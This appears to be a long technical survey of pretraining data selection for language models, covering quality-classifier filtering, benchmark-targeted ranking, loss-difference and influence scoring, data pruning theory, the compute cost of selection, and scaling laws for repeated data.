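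As the filter tightened, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, generally improved with four of the five good sets they tried. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages called openwebmath, accuracy dipped under the strictest filters, perhaps because the selected text was too specialised.

The loss on the good set itself, however, fell at first and then rose as the filter tightened, with every good set except ARC-Easy's own questions. With two of the good sets, OpenOrca (instructions answered by AI models) and KnowledgePile (web text rich in factual knowledge), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

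To explain the U-shape, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. Tightening the filter steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring tenth and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring tenth. The U-shape is the average of these opposite trends. The filter selects web pages that resemble only the part of the good set least like ordinary web text, so it implicitly filters the good set as well as the crawl. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy score, whereas fine-tuning it on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not.

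With OpenOrca as the good set, importance sampling produced a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did but worse benchmark accuracy. It beat the classifier on accuracy only when the good set was the benchmark itself.

Nait Saada and colleagues also claim that filtered data can be better than an unlimited supply of the good set. To test this, they used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated this selection as a new good set. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier to recognise the new good set, and a model trained on the top 1% of the crawl by that classifier's scores reached 53.8%. However, the new good set was itself loosely filtered web text, so the experiment partly compares a strict filter with a loose one. It doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat an equally large supply of real textbooks.

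They interpret their results as evidence that a quality filter works mainly by removing noise. They argue that the part of the good set that resembles the crawl is probably its worst part, because the crawl is so noisy. But the top tenth of KnowledgePile is also the part closest to ARC-Easy in subject and style, so likeness to the benchmark could explain the gain even if that tenth is no better in general.

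Another experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. If one text is generally better than another, a model trained on the better text should predict even the worse text better than a model trained on the worse text. This can happen because clean text is easier to learn from. The pattern mostly held when they made worse data on purpose by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but it did not hold consistently for classifier scores. In one comparison, a model trained on text with average scores predicted the top-scoring 5% better than a model trained on that 5%. The score is therefore a poor measure of general quality, and much of the gain probably comes from likeness to the benchmarks.

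### An early warning about over-optimising a proxy

A classifier score is only a proxy for a document's usefulness. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested the effect of relying on this proxy more heavily. He copied the GPT-3 filter, using OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText, as the good set. He varied α to make six datasets, discarding between 41% and 93% of the crawl's documents. Each dataset was 40 GB, so a shortage of data could not explain any differences. He trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each and tested it on 13 tasks.

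As the filter tightened, average accuracy rose and then fell. On almost every task, a looser filter produced a better model than the strictest one. Gao attributed this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. A document can score highly because it is good or because it shares superficial features with the good set. As the threshold rises, a larger share of the documents that pass do so because of superficial features.

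He also checked which text the filter was discarding, using a second classifier to estimate the share of remaining documents that resembled novels. The share held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of the crawl, then dropped sharply. A filter that recognised good writing in general should have raised the share, because junk web pages look nothing like novels. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels, also fell, but only once the filter was discarding about 80% of the crawl. The share of text resembling medical abstracts declined in the same way, slightly before accuracy on questions about medical research did.

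Gao trained only one model per dataset, and his error bars cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs. Several tasks stayed near chance or showed no clear trend. Still, the check on novels and abstracts supports his explanation, and it fits the finding by Nait Saada and colleagues that a strict filter drops whole parts of the good set. The filter may keep text that resembles ARC-Easy and remove text that resembles LAMBADA. GPT-3's developers discarded about 98.7% of their crawl, a much larger share than Gao's strictest setting removed.

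### Using benchmark questions as the target

If developers already choose their good sets by benchmark scores, they could use the benchmarks as the target directly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* does this with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which has three steps:

1. An embedding model represents the benchmark questions, together with their answers, and a random sample of 10 million web documents as points in the same space. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, not the test sets used for evaluation.
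2. Each question ranks all the sampled documents by similarity, and each document's score is the best rank it gets from any question. With more than 14,000 questions, a document has to be among roughly the 200 closest to at least one of them to reach the top 10%.
3. A fastText classifier learns to distinguish the top 10% of the sample from the rest and then scores the whole pool.

In BETR, scoring documents by their best rank gave an average of 62.2 over ten benchmarks, while scoring them by average relevance to all the questions gave 58.2. The standard deviation between training runs was only 0.24. Training the classifier on ranked web documents also helps. A classifier trained directly to distinguish benchmark questions from web pages was right 99.5% of the time, but the data it selected averaged only 59.7. The researchers suggest that this task is too easy to teach the classifier useful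 features. A question can be told from a web page by its format alone, whereas both groups in BETR consist of web pages.

The researchers trained over 500 models on 11 datasets, with compute budgets from about 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, and used the two-stage fit to calculate compute multipliers. They kept the top 10% of tokens in the main comparisons, although the best share to keep grew with compute. The two pools were the crawl after applying the RefinedWeb rules and Nemotron-CC, which has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that language models produced by rewriting web pages.

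BETR's multiplier over the DCLM-Baseline classifier was 1.8 on the first pool and 2.5 on the second. The headline figure of 2.1 lies between these. Compared with no further filtering, the multiplier was 4.7 on both pools. These figures are averages over a range of accuracies, so they don't show whether the advantage changes with scale. But BETR still led in a much longer run of about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, scoring 66.5 on the first pool against 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline.

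### How the target changes what a model can do

The average multiplier conceals large differences between tasks. These are the multipliers over the unfiltered Nemotron-CC pool for some of the ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DCLM-Baseline classifier | BETR, aimed at 39 other benchmarks | BETR, aimed at these ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 3.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
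| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Average of all ten | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* suggests that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents, and least when a skill can be learned from almost any text. This fits ARC-Easy and WinoGrande, but not TriviaQA, which depends heavily on particular facts and has a multiplier of only 3.6. The choice of target also made a large difference for PIQA. Selecting data for the ten benchmarks that include PIQA cut the compute needed for PIQA by nearly a factor of ten, while selecting for the other 39 more than doubled it compared with using no filter.

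The researchers also aimed BETR at one benchmark at a time, using models with about 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. Each model was the best or tied for the best on its target benchmark, but often did worse on others. Aiming at LAMBADA gave 75.5% on LAMBADA but 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Aiming at MMLU gave 53.0% on MMLU and 59.2% on LAMBADA. Aiming at all ten benchmarks at once gave an average score of 62.3, compared with 58.7 for the best single target. Five of the ten single targets gave a lower average than the 56.0 from training on the unfiltered pool. A developer can therefore get a specialist model by choosing the target, but the losses on other benchmarks can easily outweigh the gain.

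Ten benchmarks turned out to be a narrow target too. On the 39 benchmarks that were not among them, the longer runs on the first pool gave these averages:

| Training data | Ten targeted benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

The model with the best score on the ten benchmarks did no better on the others than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. It did worse on mathematical and symbolic problems, scoring 20.8 against the unfiltered model's 22.5. Targeting the ten did less harm on Nemotron-CC, where BETR aimed at them scored 48.5 on the other 39 benchmarks, compared with 45.0 for no filter and 50.4 for DCLM-Baseline.

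The scores on the 39 benchmarks don't compare the methods fairly. BETR aimed at the 39 selected its data using all the available examples from them, including test questions. The DCLM project's filter probably benefited too, because all 39 come from the project's own evaluation suite and it chose its positive examples by benchmark results. The first column of scores is a cleaner test of a broad target, because BETR aimed at the 39 never used those ten benchmarks and still matched DCLM-Baseline on them.

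### Recovering useful text from low-scored documents

A single score also doesn't show why a document did badly. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon (2026) looked for good text among documents that a typical filter would reject. They used a private web collection that three classifiers had together sorted into 200 quality levels. Production training mostly uses level 200. They searched two lower ranges, levels 191 to 199 and levels 150 to 190.

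Varshney and colleagues labelled documents on 14 properties, such as the education a reader needs, the amount of reasoning, and how quickly the information goes out of date. They used a large language model to label 14 million documents, then trained smaller models, which need less compute, to reproduce its labels. They first trained models on text selected by one property at a time, then combined the best properties into 12 filters and tested each one.

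Timeliness was the strongest single property. Selecting only text that stays true indefinitely was enough to make levels 191 to 199 better training data than unfiltered level 200 for mathematics and coding. The best combined filter also required some reasoning and a reader above the most general level. It kept 10.3% of levels 191 to 199. This table compares the resulting loss on correct answers with that of two unfiltered datasets:

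| Benchmark | Change from unfiltered levels 191–199 | Change from unfiltered level 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva-Math (mathematics) | −18.0% | −10.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −6.2% | −2.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −2.0% | about +4% |

On two coding benchmarks, the loss was 13.7% lower than with level 200. Even filtered text from levels 150 to 190 beat unfiltered level 200 on coding, though not on mathematics. The filter recovered about as much text from levels 191 to 199 as level 200 contains, if all 200 levels are similar in size, as the sizes given for the two groups suggest.

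These results show that the combined score missed something useful, but they don't show that the rejected text is better than the accepted text. Filtering for timeliness also improved level 200, so the fairest comparison for the best combined filter would be with level 200 after the same filter. The gains are in loss and may not bring equal gains in accuracy. Varshney and colleagues also picked the best of 12 filters using the same five benchmarks they report, four of which cover mathematics and coding. Results on MMLU, the only broad test of knowledge, were up to 5.8% worse under some of the strict filters than with unfiltered text from the same levels. The recovered text therefore seems most useful as an addition when training for mathematics and coding.

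### Choosing a target and checking it

The reputation of a source is a poor guide to its value as a target. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares several targets by the average score they produced on the ten benchmarks, none of which the targets included:

| Target | Average score |
|---|---|
| GitHub | 52.3 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 52.6 |
| Wikipedia | 55.9 |
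| No filter | 56.0 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 56.3 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 | 60.2 |
| DM Mathematics (generated exercises) | 60.4 |
| 39 varied benchmarks | 60.9 |

The three best targets consist largely of questions and answers, but that format can't fully explain why they helped, because Stack Exchange shares it and barely helped. Selecting web pages that resemble Wikipedia didn't help on these tests, but that is little evidence about the value of Wikipedia itself as training data.

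Increasing the number of benchmarks in the target from one to five made no clear difference, but each increase beyond five improved the average score on benchmarks outside the target. Developers should therefore start with a target of dozens of varied tasks if they want a general model, or use examples of the work the model will do if they want a specialist.

The positive and negative examples should differ only in quality. Nait Saada and colleagues found that their OpenOrca classifier favoured short documents, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages. Changing the lengths of the positive examples did not remove this bias until they also used shorter negatives. High accuracy can be a sign that a classifier is relying on a shortcut such as length, as with the classifier that was right 99.5% of the time and chose worse data.

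A bad target often does not show in the scores that the developer used to choose it. Developers can detect it more clearly by measuring loss on separate kinds of text that the model should handle, such as fiction or medicine, as the filter tightens. Gao's count of novel-like documents is a version of this check that takes less compute, and it showed a problem before accuracy fell. Developers can also test on benchmarks that played no part in choosing the target. Finally, they can compare results with those from unfiltered data on each task separately, because an average multiplier of 3.0 can include a task that needs more than twice as much compute as it did without filtering.

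Low overlap with another filter's selections is not a sign of a bad target. BETR, when it targeted the 39 benchmarks, shared only 32% of its top documents with the DCLM-Baseline classifier, yet the models trained on the two selections had almost the same average scores.

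## Selecting data with signals from a model, and whether the cost is repaid

A fastText classifier scores a page by its words, and running it over a whole crawl takes very little compute compared with training. A language model can better estimate how much another model would gain by training on the page, but running it over the pool takes compute that could have gone to training. Model-aware selection is worthwhile only if it saves more compute than it uses.

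### Three signals on one example

Perplexity is e raised to a document's average loss per token. It is effectively the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

The loss difference is measured between a general model and a copy of it trained further on some target text. If the copy predicts a document better than the original does, the document probably has something in common with the target text.

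A document's influence estimates how much one training step on it would lower the loss on the target. The estimate is η(g · g_target), where η is the learning rate, g is the document's gradient and g_target is the target's gradient. This is the first term in Wang and colleagues' formula for a single training step, with the sign reversed so that a high score is good.

In the invented example below, the target is a set of science questions, η is 0.01 and g_target is (2, 1). A real gradient has one component for every parameter in the model.

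| Document | Loss, general model | Perplexity | Loss, tuned copy | Loss difference | Gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 | −0.1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.002 |
| Worked physics problem | 2.6 | 13.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.025 |
| Passage from a novel | 3.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | −0.1 | (−0.2, 0.3) | −0.001 |
| List of part numbers | 5.0 | 148.4 | 5.0 | 0 | (−1, 2) | 0 |

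Keeping the middle of the perplexity range would remove the cookie notice and the part numbers, but it can't separate the physics problem from the novel. The other two signals identify the physics problem, but they need a target, and a badly chosen one makes them select the wrong data, just as it does with a quality classifier.

### Loss differences: CoLoR-Filter and Rho-1

Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, derived the loss difference from Bayes' rule. They wanted the training set S that makes the target text T most probable. By Bayes' rule,

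Pr(T | S) = Pr(S | T) Pr(T) / Pr(S)

Pr(T) is the same for every S, so the best S has the highest ratio of Pr(S | T) to Pr(S). The tuned copy estimates the numerator and the general model estimates the denominator, so the logarithm of the ratio is the loss difference summed over the documents in S. A quality classifier estimates a ratio of the same form from word patterns. Both methods score each document separately, so either can keep two documents with the same content.

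In 2024, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used two models of 150 million parameters to select text from C4 for a model of 1.2 billion parameters. Their baseline was the larger model trained on 25 billion tokens chosen at random from C4. When the target was a collection of books, the model trained on selected data matched the baseline's loss on books with 25 times fewer tokens. When the target was eight multiple-choice benchmarks, it matched the baseline's accuracy with 11 times fewer. The saving would presumably be smaller if the baseline used text chosen by a good classifier.

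Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, applied a similar idea to single tokens. They trained a reference model on carefully chosen text and scored each token by its excess loss:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

Suppose the model in training gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the reference model gives it 0.6. The excess loss is 3.00 − 0.51 = 2.49, so the token is probably worth learning. The excess loss is near zero for a digit in a random serial number, which both models find hard to predict, and for a word that both predict easily. The model still processes the whole text but trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss.

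Lin and colleagues trained two existing models further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, using the top 60% of tokens for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and the top 70% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average accuracy on nine sets of mathematical problems was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. The larger model's was 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. Both reached the accuracy of ordinary training five to ten times sooner.

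Part of this gain may come from the reference model's training data rather than from selection. The reference model was trained on 500 million tokens of good mathematical text that the baseline was not trained on, some of it written by GPT models. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for models that match images with captions. They argue that when a pre-trained model chooses the data, the benefit of selection is mixed up with the benefit of passing on what that model has already learned.

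Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested whether selection helps without outside knowledge by having a model filter its own training data. The model started training on all the data, then periodically scored the whole dataset and doubled the weight of the best 30% or 40%. With 11.5 million image–caption pairs, this beat training on all the data for the same number of samples, including those used to train the filter. So selection can help without outside knowledge, at least for image–caption data, though the comparison leaves out the compute used for scoring.

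### Influence and learned scores

Computing exact influence would mean retraining the model without each document in turn, so practical methods approximate it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe DsDm as fitting a linear approximation of how training examples affect the target, then keeping the examples with the highest scores. LESS, a method for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), compares compressed gradients instead. According to figures collected by Yin and Rush (2024) in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, LESS running on a single Nvidia A100 processor took 6 hours to train a model briefly on a sample of the data, 48 hours to compute gradients and less than a minute to choose the examples.

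A document that helps early in training may be redundant later, so ideally the developer would recompute the scores as the model learns. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading methods mostly score all the data once, before training, because repeated scoring takes too much compute.

Meta-learning replaces the fixed formula with a trained scoring network. The network gives each document a weight, a model trains for a while on the weighted documents, and the developer adjusts the network in the direction that would have lowered the model's held-out loss. Google DeepMind's DataRater finds that direction by differentiating through the model's training steps. Such a network can favor kinds of useful text that nobody thought to define, but every adjustment requires training the model for a while.

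### Why pruning could beat a power law

The most ambitious claim for data selection is that it could change the exponent of a scaling law as well as the constants. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) made this case with a model simple enough to analyse mathematically.

The model is a perceptron, which classifies inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. A "teacher" perceptron with weights T defines the true boundary and labels random inputs x with y = sign(T · x). A "student" has to recover the boundary from labelled examples. Before it trains, a briefly trained "probe" with weights J computes the margin of every example:

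m = J · (yx)

An example's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, so examples with smaller margins are harder. The developer keeps a fraction f of the examples, normally the hardest, and trains a new student on them.

Without pruning, the student's error is proportional to 1/α, where α is the number of examples per parameter. This power law arises because a random example usually falls far from the boundary, where the student already classifies examples correctly. Hard examples show where the boundary lies, so each adds more information.

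If the developer keeps the same share of a growing pool, the error falls exponentially at first, then returns to a power law with the same exponent. To sustain the exponential fall, the developer has to keep a smaller share as the pool grows. Each additional example then still provides about one nat of information, whereas the information from each additional random example falls towards zero.

The error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept only if the pool they come from grows faster than that number, and someone has to collect and score the whole pool. The scores also have to be accurate. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Below these limits, the error follows a power law again.

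The theory also predicts that which examples are best to keep depends on the size of the pool. When data are plentiful, the student learns the easy cases anyway, so the hard ones are more useful. When data are scarce, a student trained only on hard examples overfits to them before it has learned roughly where the boundary is, so it does better with easy ones.

Sorscher and colleagues reproduced this switch in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Error also fell faster than a power law on three image datasets, over the range they tested. The gains were modest on ImageNet, the largest. Most of the scoring methods they compared did badly, and the best could discard only about 20% of the images without reducing accuracy.

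*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes the central claim, arguing that pruning by scores generally fails when the developer keeps 30% of the data or less, the range where the theory requires it to work. Both positions can be right if the scores available in practice are inaccurate, because the theory predicts this kind of limit when the probe is poor.

### From image labels to web text

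In the theory, the teacher's labels are always correct, so an example near the boundary is hard but not mislabeled. On web text, however, a language model can have a high loss either because a page contains a difficult proof or because it contains garbled characters. Nicolicioiu and colleagues describe distinguishing hard samples from noisy ones as an unsolved problem.

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tested data pruning for language models. They took 7.6 billion tokens of web text that had already passed through basic filters and measured its perplexity with reference models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained 124-million-parameter models on the text with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, keeping 10% to 70% of the total. Each model trained on 33 billion tokens, so those with less text repeated it more often.

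Marion and colleagues found that text with the lowest perplexity made the worst training data, which fits the prediction that easy examples add little when data are plentiful. Text in the middle of the perplexity range gave the best results, probably because the hardest text contained more noise. They used a pool of only one size, so they did not test whether the best choice changes as data become scarce.

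The gains were small. Keeping the middle 50% lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with no pruning, a reduction in loss of 0.01. For models of 1.5 billion parameters, the best improvement was 1.5%, but at this size some models trained on randomly pruned data also beat the one trained on all the data. Discarding text at random shouldn't help, so differences this small may be partly noise.

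The good results also required the largest reference model. Data chosen with the 124-million-parameter reference models gave perplexities at least 2.2% higher than the best data chosen with the 52-billion-parameter model, slightly worse than no pruning. Scoring 7.6 billion tokens with a 52-billion-parameter model takes about 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP, while training a 124-million-parameter model on 33 billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^19. The selection therefore used around 32 times as much compute as the training it was meant to improve.

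Later evidence that pruning improves the scaling law for language models is hard to assess. In the talk *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, Morcos (2026), one of Sorscher's co-authors who now runs a data-curation company, reports large savings but also says that commercial incentives discourage publishing the methods.

### Counting the cost of selection

Yin and Rush write the total cost of choosing and training on k examples as

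C(k) = ck + the cost of scoring every example in the pool

where c is the cost of training on one example. The developer pays the second part in full even when keeping very little.

Computing a document's loss takes a third of the compute of training the same model on it, and computing its gradient takes about as much as training on it. If the selecting model is as large as the model being trained, scoring the pool by gradients takes about as much compute as training on all of it.

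Yin and Rush fine-tuned more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on up to 96 million tokens of instructions and answers. They compared random selection with four methods: keyword matching, embedding comparison, perplexity, and LESS. The last two always used a 7-billion-parameter model for scoring. For a fixed number of training tokens, LESS gave the best results and perplexity was usually second. For a fixed total compute budget, keyword matching and embedding comparison gave the best results at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and perplexity and LESS did better only at 70 billion.

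Their cost estimates explain why. Suppose a developer has enough compute for half a pass over the whole dataset. This table shows the share of the data left to train on after paying for selection:

| Model being trained | Keyword matching | Perplexity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 50% | 16% | cannot afford the scoring |
| 13 billion parameters | 50% | 32% | cannot afford the scoring |
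| 70 billion parameters | 50% | 47% | 33% |

Yin and Rush fitted curves to the results for 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They estimated that selecting data by perplexity saves as much compute as it uses once the trained model is about 5 times as large as the selecting model, and that selecting by gradients does so at about 10 times. With a 7-billion-parameter selector, those thresholds are about 35 and 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter runs fit this estimate, but two model sizes are weak evidence for it, and every run made a single pass over its data.

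The ratios should not be carried over to pre-training unchanged, because they also depend on how much of the pool the developer keeps. Let R be the size of the trained model divided by the size of the selecting model, and s the retained share. For every token kept, the selector has to score 1/s tokens, so the cost of selection as a fraction of the cost of training is

1/(3Rs) for perplexity, and 1/(Rs) for gradients

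In the DataComp-LM run with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, a selector that keeps 10% of the pool has to score 1.38 trillion tokens.

| Selection method | Size of selecting model | Selection cost (FLOP) | Share of training cost | Compute multiplier needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, R = 5 | 1.4 billion | 3.8 × 10^21 | 67% | 1.67 |
| Gradients, R = 10 | 690 million | 5.7 × 10^21 | 100% | 2.0 |
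| Loss difference | two of 150 million | 0.8 × 10^21 | 14% | 1.14 |

The multiplier in the last column is relative to the best data the developer could have chosen with almost no compute. This baseline is hard to beat, since low-compute methods such as BETR already do well. At the ratios from the fine-tuning study, a perplexity or gradient method would have to improve on these methods by another 67% or 100% to be worth using for a single run.

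Counting the compute used for scoring also reduces the headline saving of CoLoR-Filter. Training a 1.2-billion-parameter model takes 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP on 25 billion random tokens and 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP on 1 billion selected tokens, a saving of a factor of 25. If the two small models had to score 16 tokens for every one kept, the saving would fall to a factor of about 11. If they had to score 64, it would fall to about 4, which is still large.

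Whether selection repays its compute therefore depends largely on whether a very small model can choose data for a very large one. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10% of the available data, two selectors of 150 million parameters each would add only 1.4% to the training compute. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that selectors of this size worked for a model eight times as large, while Marion and colleagues found that small models gave poor perplexity scores. One possible reason for the different results is that a small model's weaknesses raise its loss on a document both before and after tuning, so they partly cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other, but they remain in a raw perplexity score.

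### One selected dataset for many runs

The developer scores the data only once, so the scoring compute per run falls if several runs use the result. In the example above, gradient selection doubles the compute for a single run but adds only 5% to each run if twenty share the scores. For this reason, Sorscher and colleagues propose "foundation datasets", which one group would prune carefully and many others would train on.

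Yin and Rush calculated how many tasks LESS needs to break even when a developer fine-tunes a separate model for each task but reuses the same gradients to choose data for all of them. With 7-billion-parameter models tested on MMLU, LESS matched the most efficient alternatives at 10 tasks and outperformed them at 20. With 13-billion-parameter models, it matched them at 5 tasks and outperformed them at 10.

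Reusing a selected dataset only works if the same data suit every run. A dataset chosen for science questions won't suit a model meant for fiction, and Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025) argue in *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* that the best data also change with the compute budget.

Their method, CADS, makes the budget part of the selection problem. It looks for the subset m that minimises

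L_val(θ_C(m))

where θ_C(m) are the parameters of a model trained on m with budget C, and L_val is that model's held-out loss. The budget is the total number of times that the model processes an example, so a smaller subset gets more passes. CADS gives every example, or every source, a probability of inclusion. In its direct form, it samples several subsets, trains a model on each, and raises the probability of examples in the subsets that did well. To avoid so many complete training runs, the faster form replaces them with a fitted estimate of the training loss that a subset of a given size can reach within the budget.

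In one experiment, Wan and colleagues divided 45,000 CIFAR-10 images into five equal sources with noise levels from 0% to 90%. With a budget of 90,000 image uses, enough for ten passes over the clean source, CADS selected almost only clean images. With 225,000 uses, it also selected images from the source with 22.5% noise and very few from the one with 45%. It never used the two noisiest sources.

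They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,000 good examples of instructions with answers and 9,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the resulting perplexity, where lower is better:

| Budget (example uses) | Good examples only | All examples | CADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.01 | 8.26 | 8.01 |
| 20,000 | 8.02 | 8.01 | 7.92 |
| 30,000 | 8.21 | 7.90 | 7.85 |
| 50,000 | 8.87 | 7.77 | 7.77 |

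At the smallest budget, CADS did no better than using only the good examples, and at the largest it did no better than using all of them. At budgets in between, it beat both simple choices, but by only about 1%. Here it mainly helped by finding the budget at which to switch from the good examples to all of them, which a developer could also find by trying both. Wan and colleagues' largest reported gain, 14.42 percentage points, was on images, against a baseline that sampled all sources equally. None of their experiments involved pre-training a language model.

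CADS also takes more compute than five ordinary training runs if the developer uses its selection only once. Wan and colleagues put the total compute at (5/A + 2γ)C, where C is the compute for one ordinary run on the full dataset, A is the number of times the developer uses the selection, and γ is less than 1. They state that five uses reduce this to 2γC, but their formula gives (1 + 2γ)C.

They expect developers to justify the compute spent selecting data by reusing it across models and experiments. Their results limit this reuse, since data chosen for 10,000 example uses would be a poor choice for 50,000. Runs with similar budgets can share one selection, but small proxy runs and the large run that follows them may need different selections.

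## Repeating good data or admitting weaker data

When a strict filter leaves fewer tokens than a training run needs, the developer can repeat the good text or lower the threshold to admit some of the rejected text. The better choice depends on how quickly text loses value with repetition and how much worse the rejected text is.

### The effective-data formula

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on repeated samples of C4 and fitted a formula for the value of repetition. Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats, so a run of four epochs has R = 3. The formula assumes that each pass is worth a fraction 1 − δ of the pass before it. The whole run is then worth as much as a single pass over

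D' = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

fresh tokens. Summing the geometric series gives

D' = U + U × ((1 − δ)/δ) × (1 − (1 − δ)^R)

Now write R* for (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, (1 − δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*), so

D' = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

This effective number of tokens replaces D in the Chinchilla law. Muennighoff and colleagues obtained R* = 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. The formula then gives these values:

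| Epochs | Effective data, in multiples of U | Average value of a repeated token | Value of a token in the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 | 0 |

Repeating data a few times is almost as good as training on new data, and direct measurements support this. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion.

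The formula also gives a break-even point for filtering. Suppose a strict filter makes each token worth q tokens of a looser pool that is ten times as large. Taking the size of the strict dataset as one unit, ten passes over it are worth 7.8q units of loose data, and one pass over the loose pool is worth 10, so the strict filter is better if q is above 1.28. With a pool 40 times as large and 40 passes, q has to be above 2.6. The compute multipliers for benchmark-targeted ranking imply that DCLM-Baseline's classifier is worth a factor of about 2.6 over a pool filtered only with the RefinedWeb rules. On these figures, a developer could repeat DCLM-Baseline dozens of times before the looser pool became as good a choice.

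A developer can also combine the two options. After R repeats, another pass over the good text is worth about q × e^(−R/R*) fresh tokens of weaker text per token. Repeating is therefore the better choice until

R = R* ln q

and after that the developer should add fresh weaker text. For q = 1.2 this happens after about 3 repeats, for q = 1.5 after 6, and for q = 2 after 11.

### Where the formula is too generous

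In the formula, effective data can level off but never fall, so it can't describe a run where more repetition makes the model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw such runs and excluded the ones they could identify from the fit. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that about a quarter of their comparable multi-epoch runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same data.

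The value of R* also depends on the rest of the fit. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it together with a similar formula for parameters, which gives extra parameters diminishing value when a model is too large for its dataset. Without that correction, the same runs give R* = 2.9, and ten epochs count as 3.8 datasets' worth of unique data instead of 7.8. Lovelace and colleagues traced this dependence to the underlying Chinchilla constants, which came from another team's runs and explained only 71% of the variation in loss among single-epoch runs. New constants fitted to the right runs explained 99% and made the correction for excess parameters unnecessary.

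Lovelace and colleagues prefer to count every repeated token as a full token and add a separate penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text at the expense of new text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token, since a large model can memorise a small dataset more easily. Adding this penalty, which has one extra constant, P, explained 95% of the variation in loss among multi-epoch runs of up to 16 epochs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

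Lovelace and colleagues also trained the model that each law recommended for the same data and compute. The penalty in this test was a more flexible version with four constants. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP:

| Law used to choose the run | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, ignoring repetition | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
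| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

A developer with spare compute may do better by training a larger model than by making more passes over the same data, although the larger model takes more compute to run.

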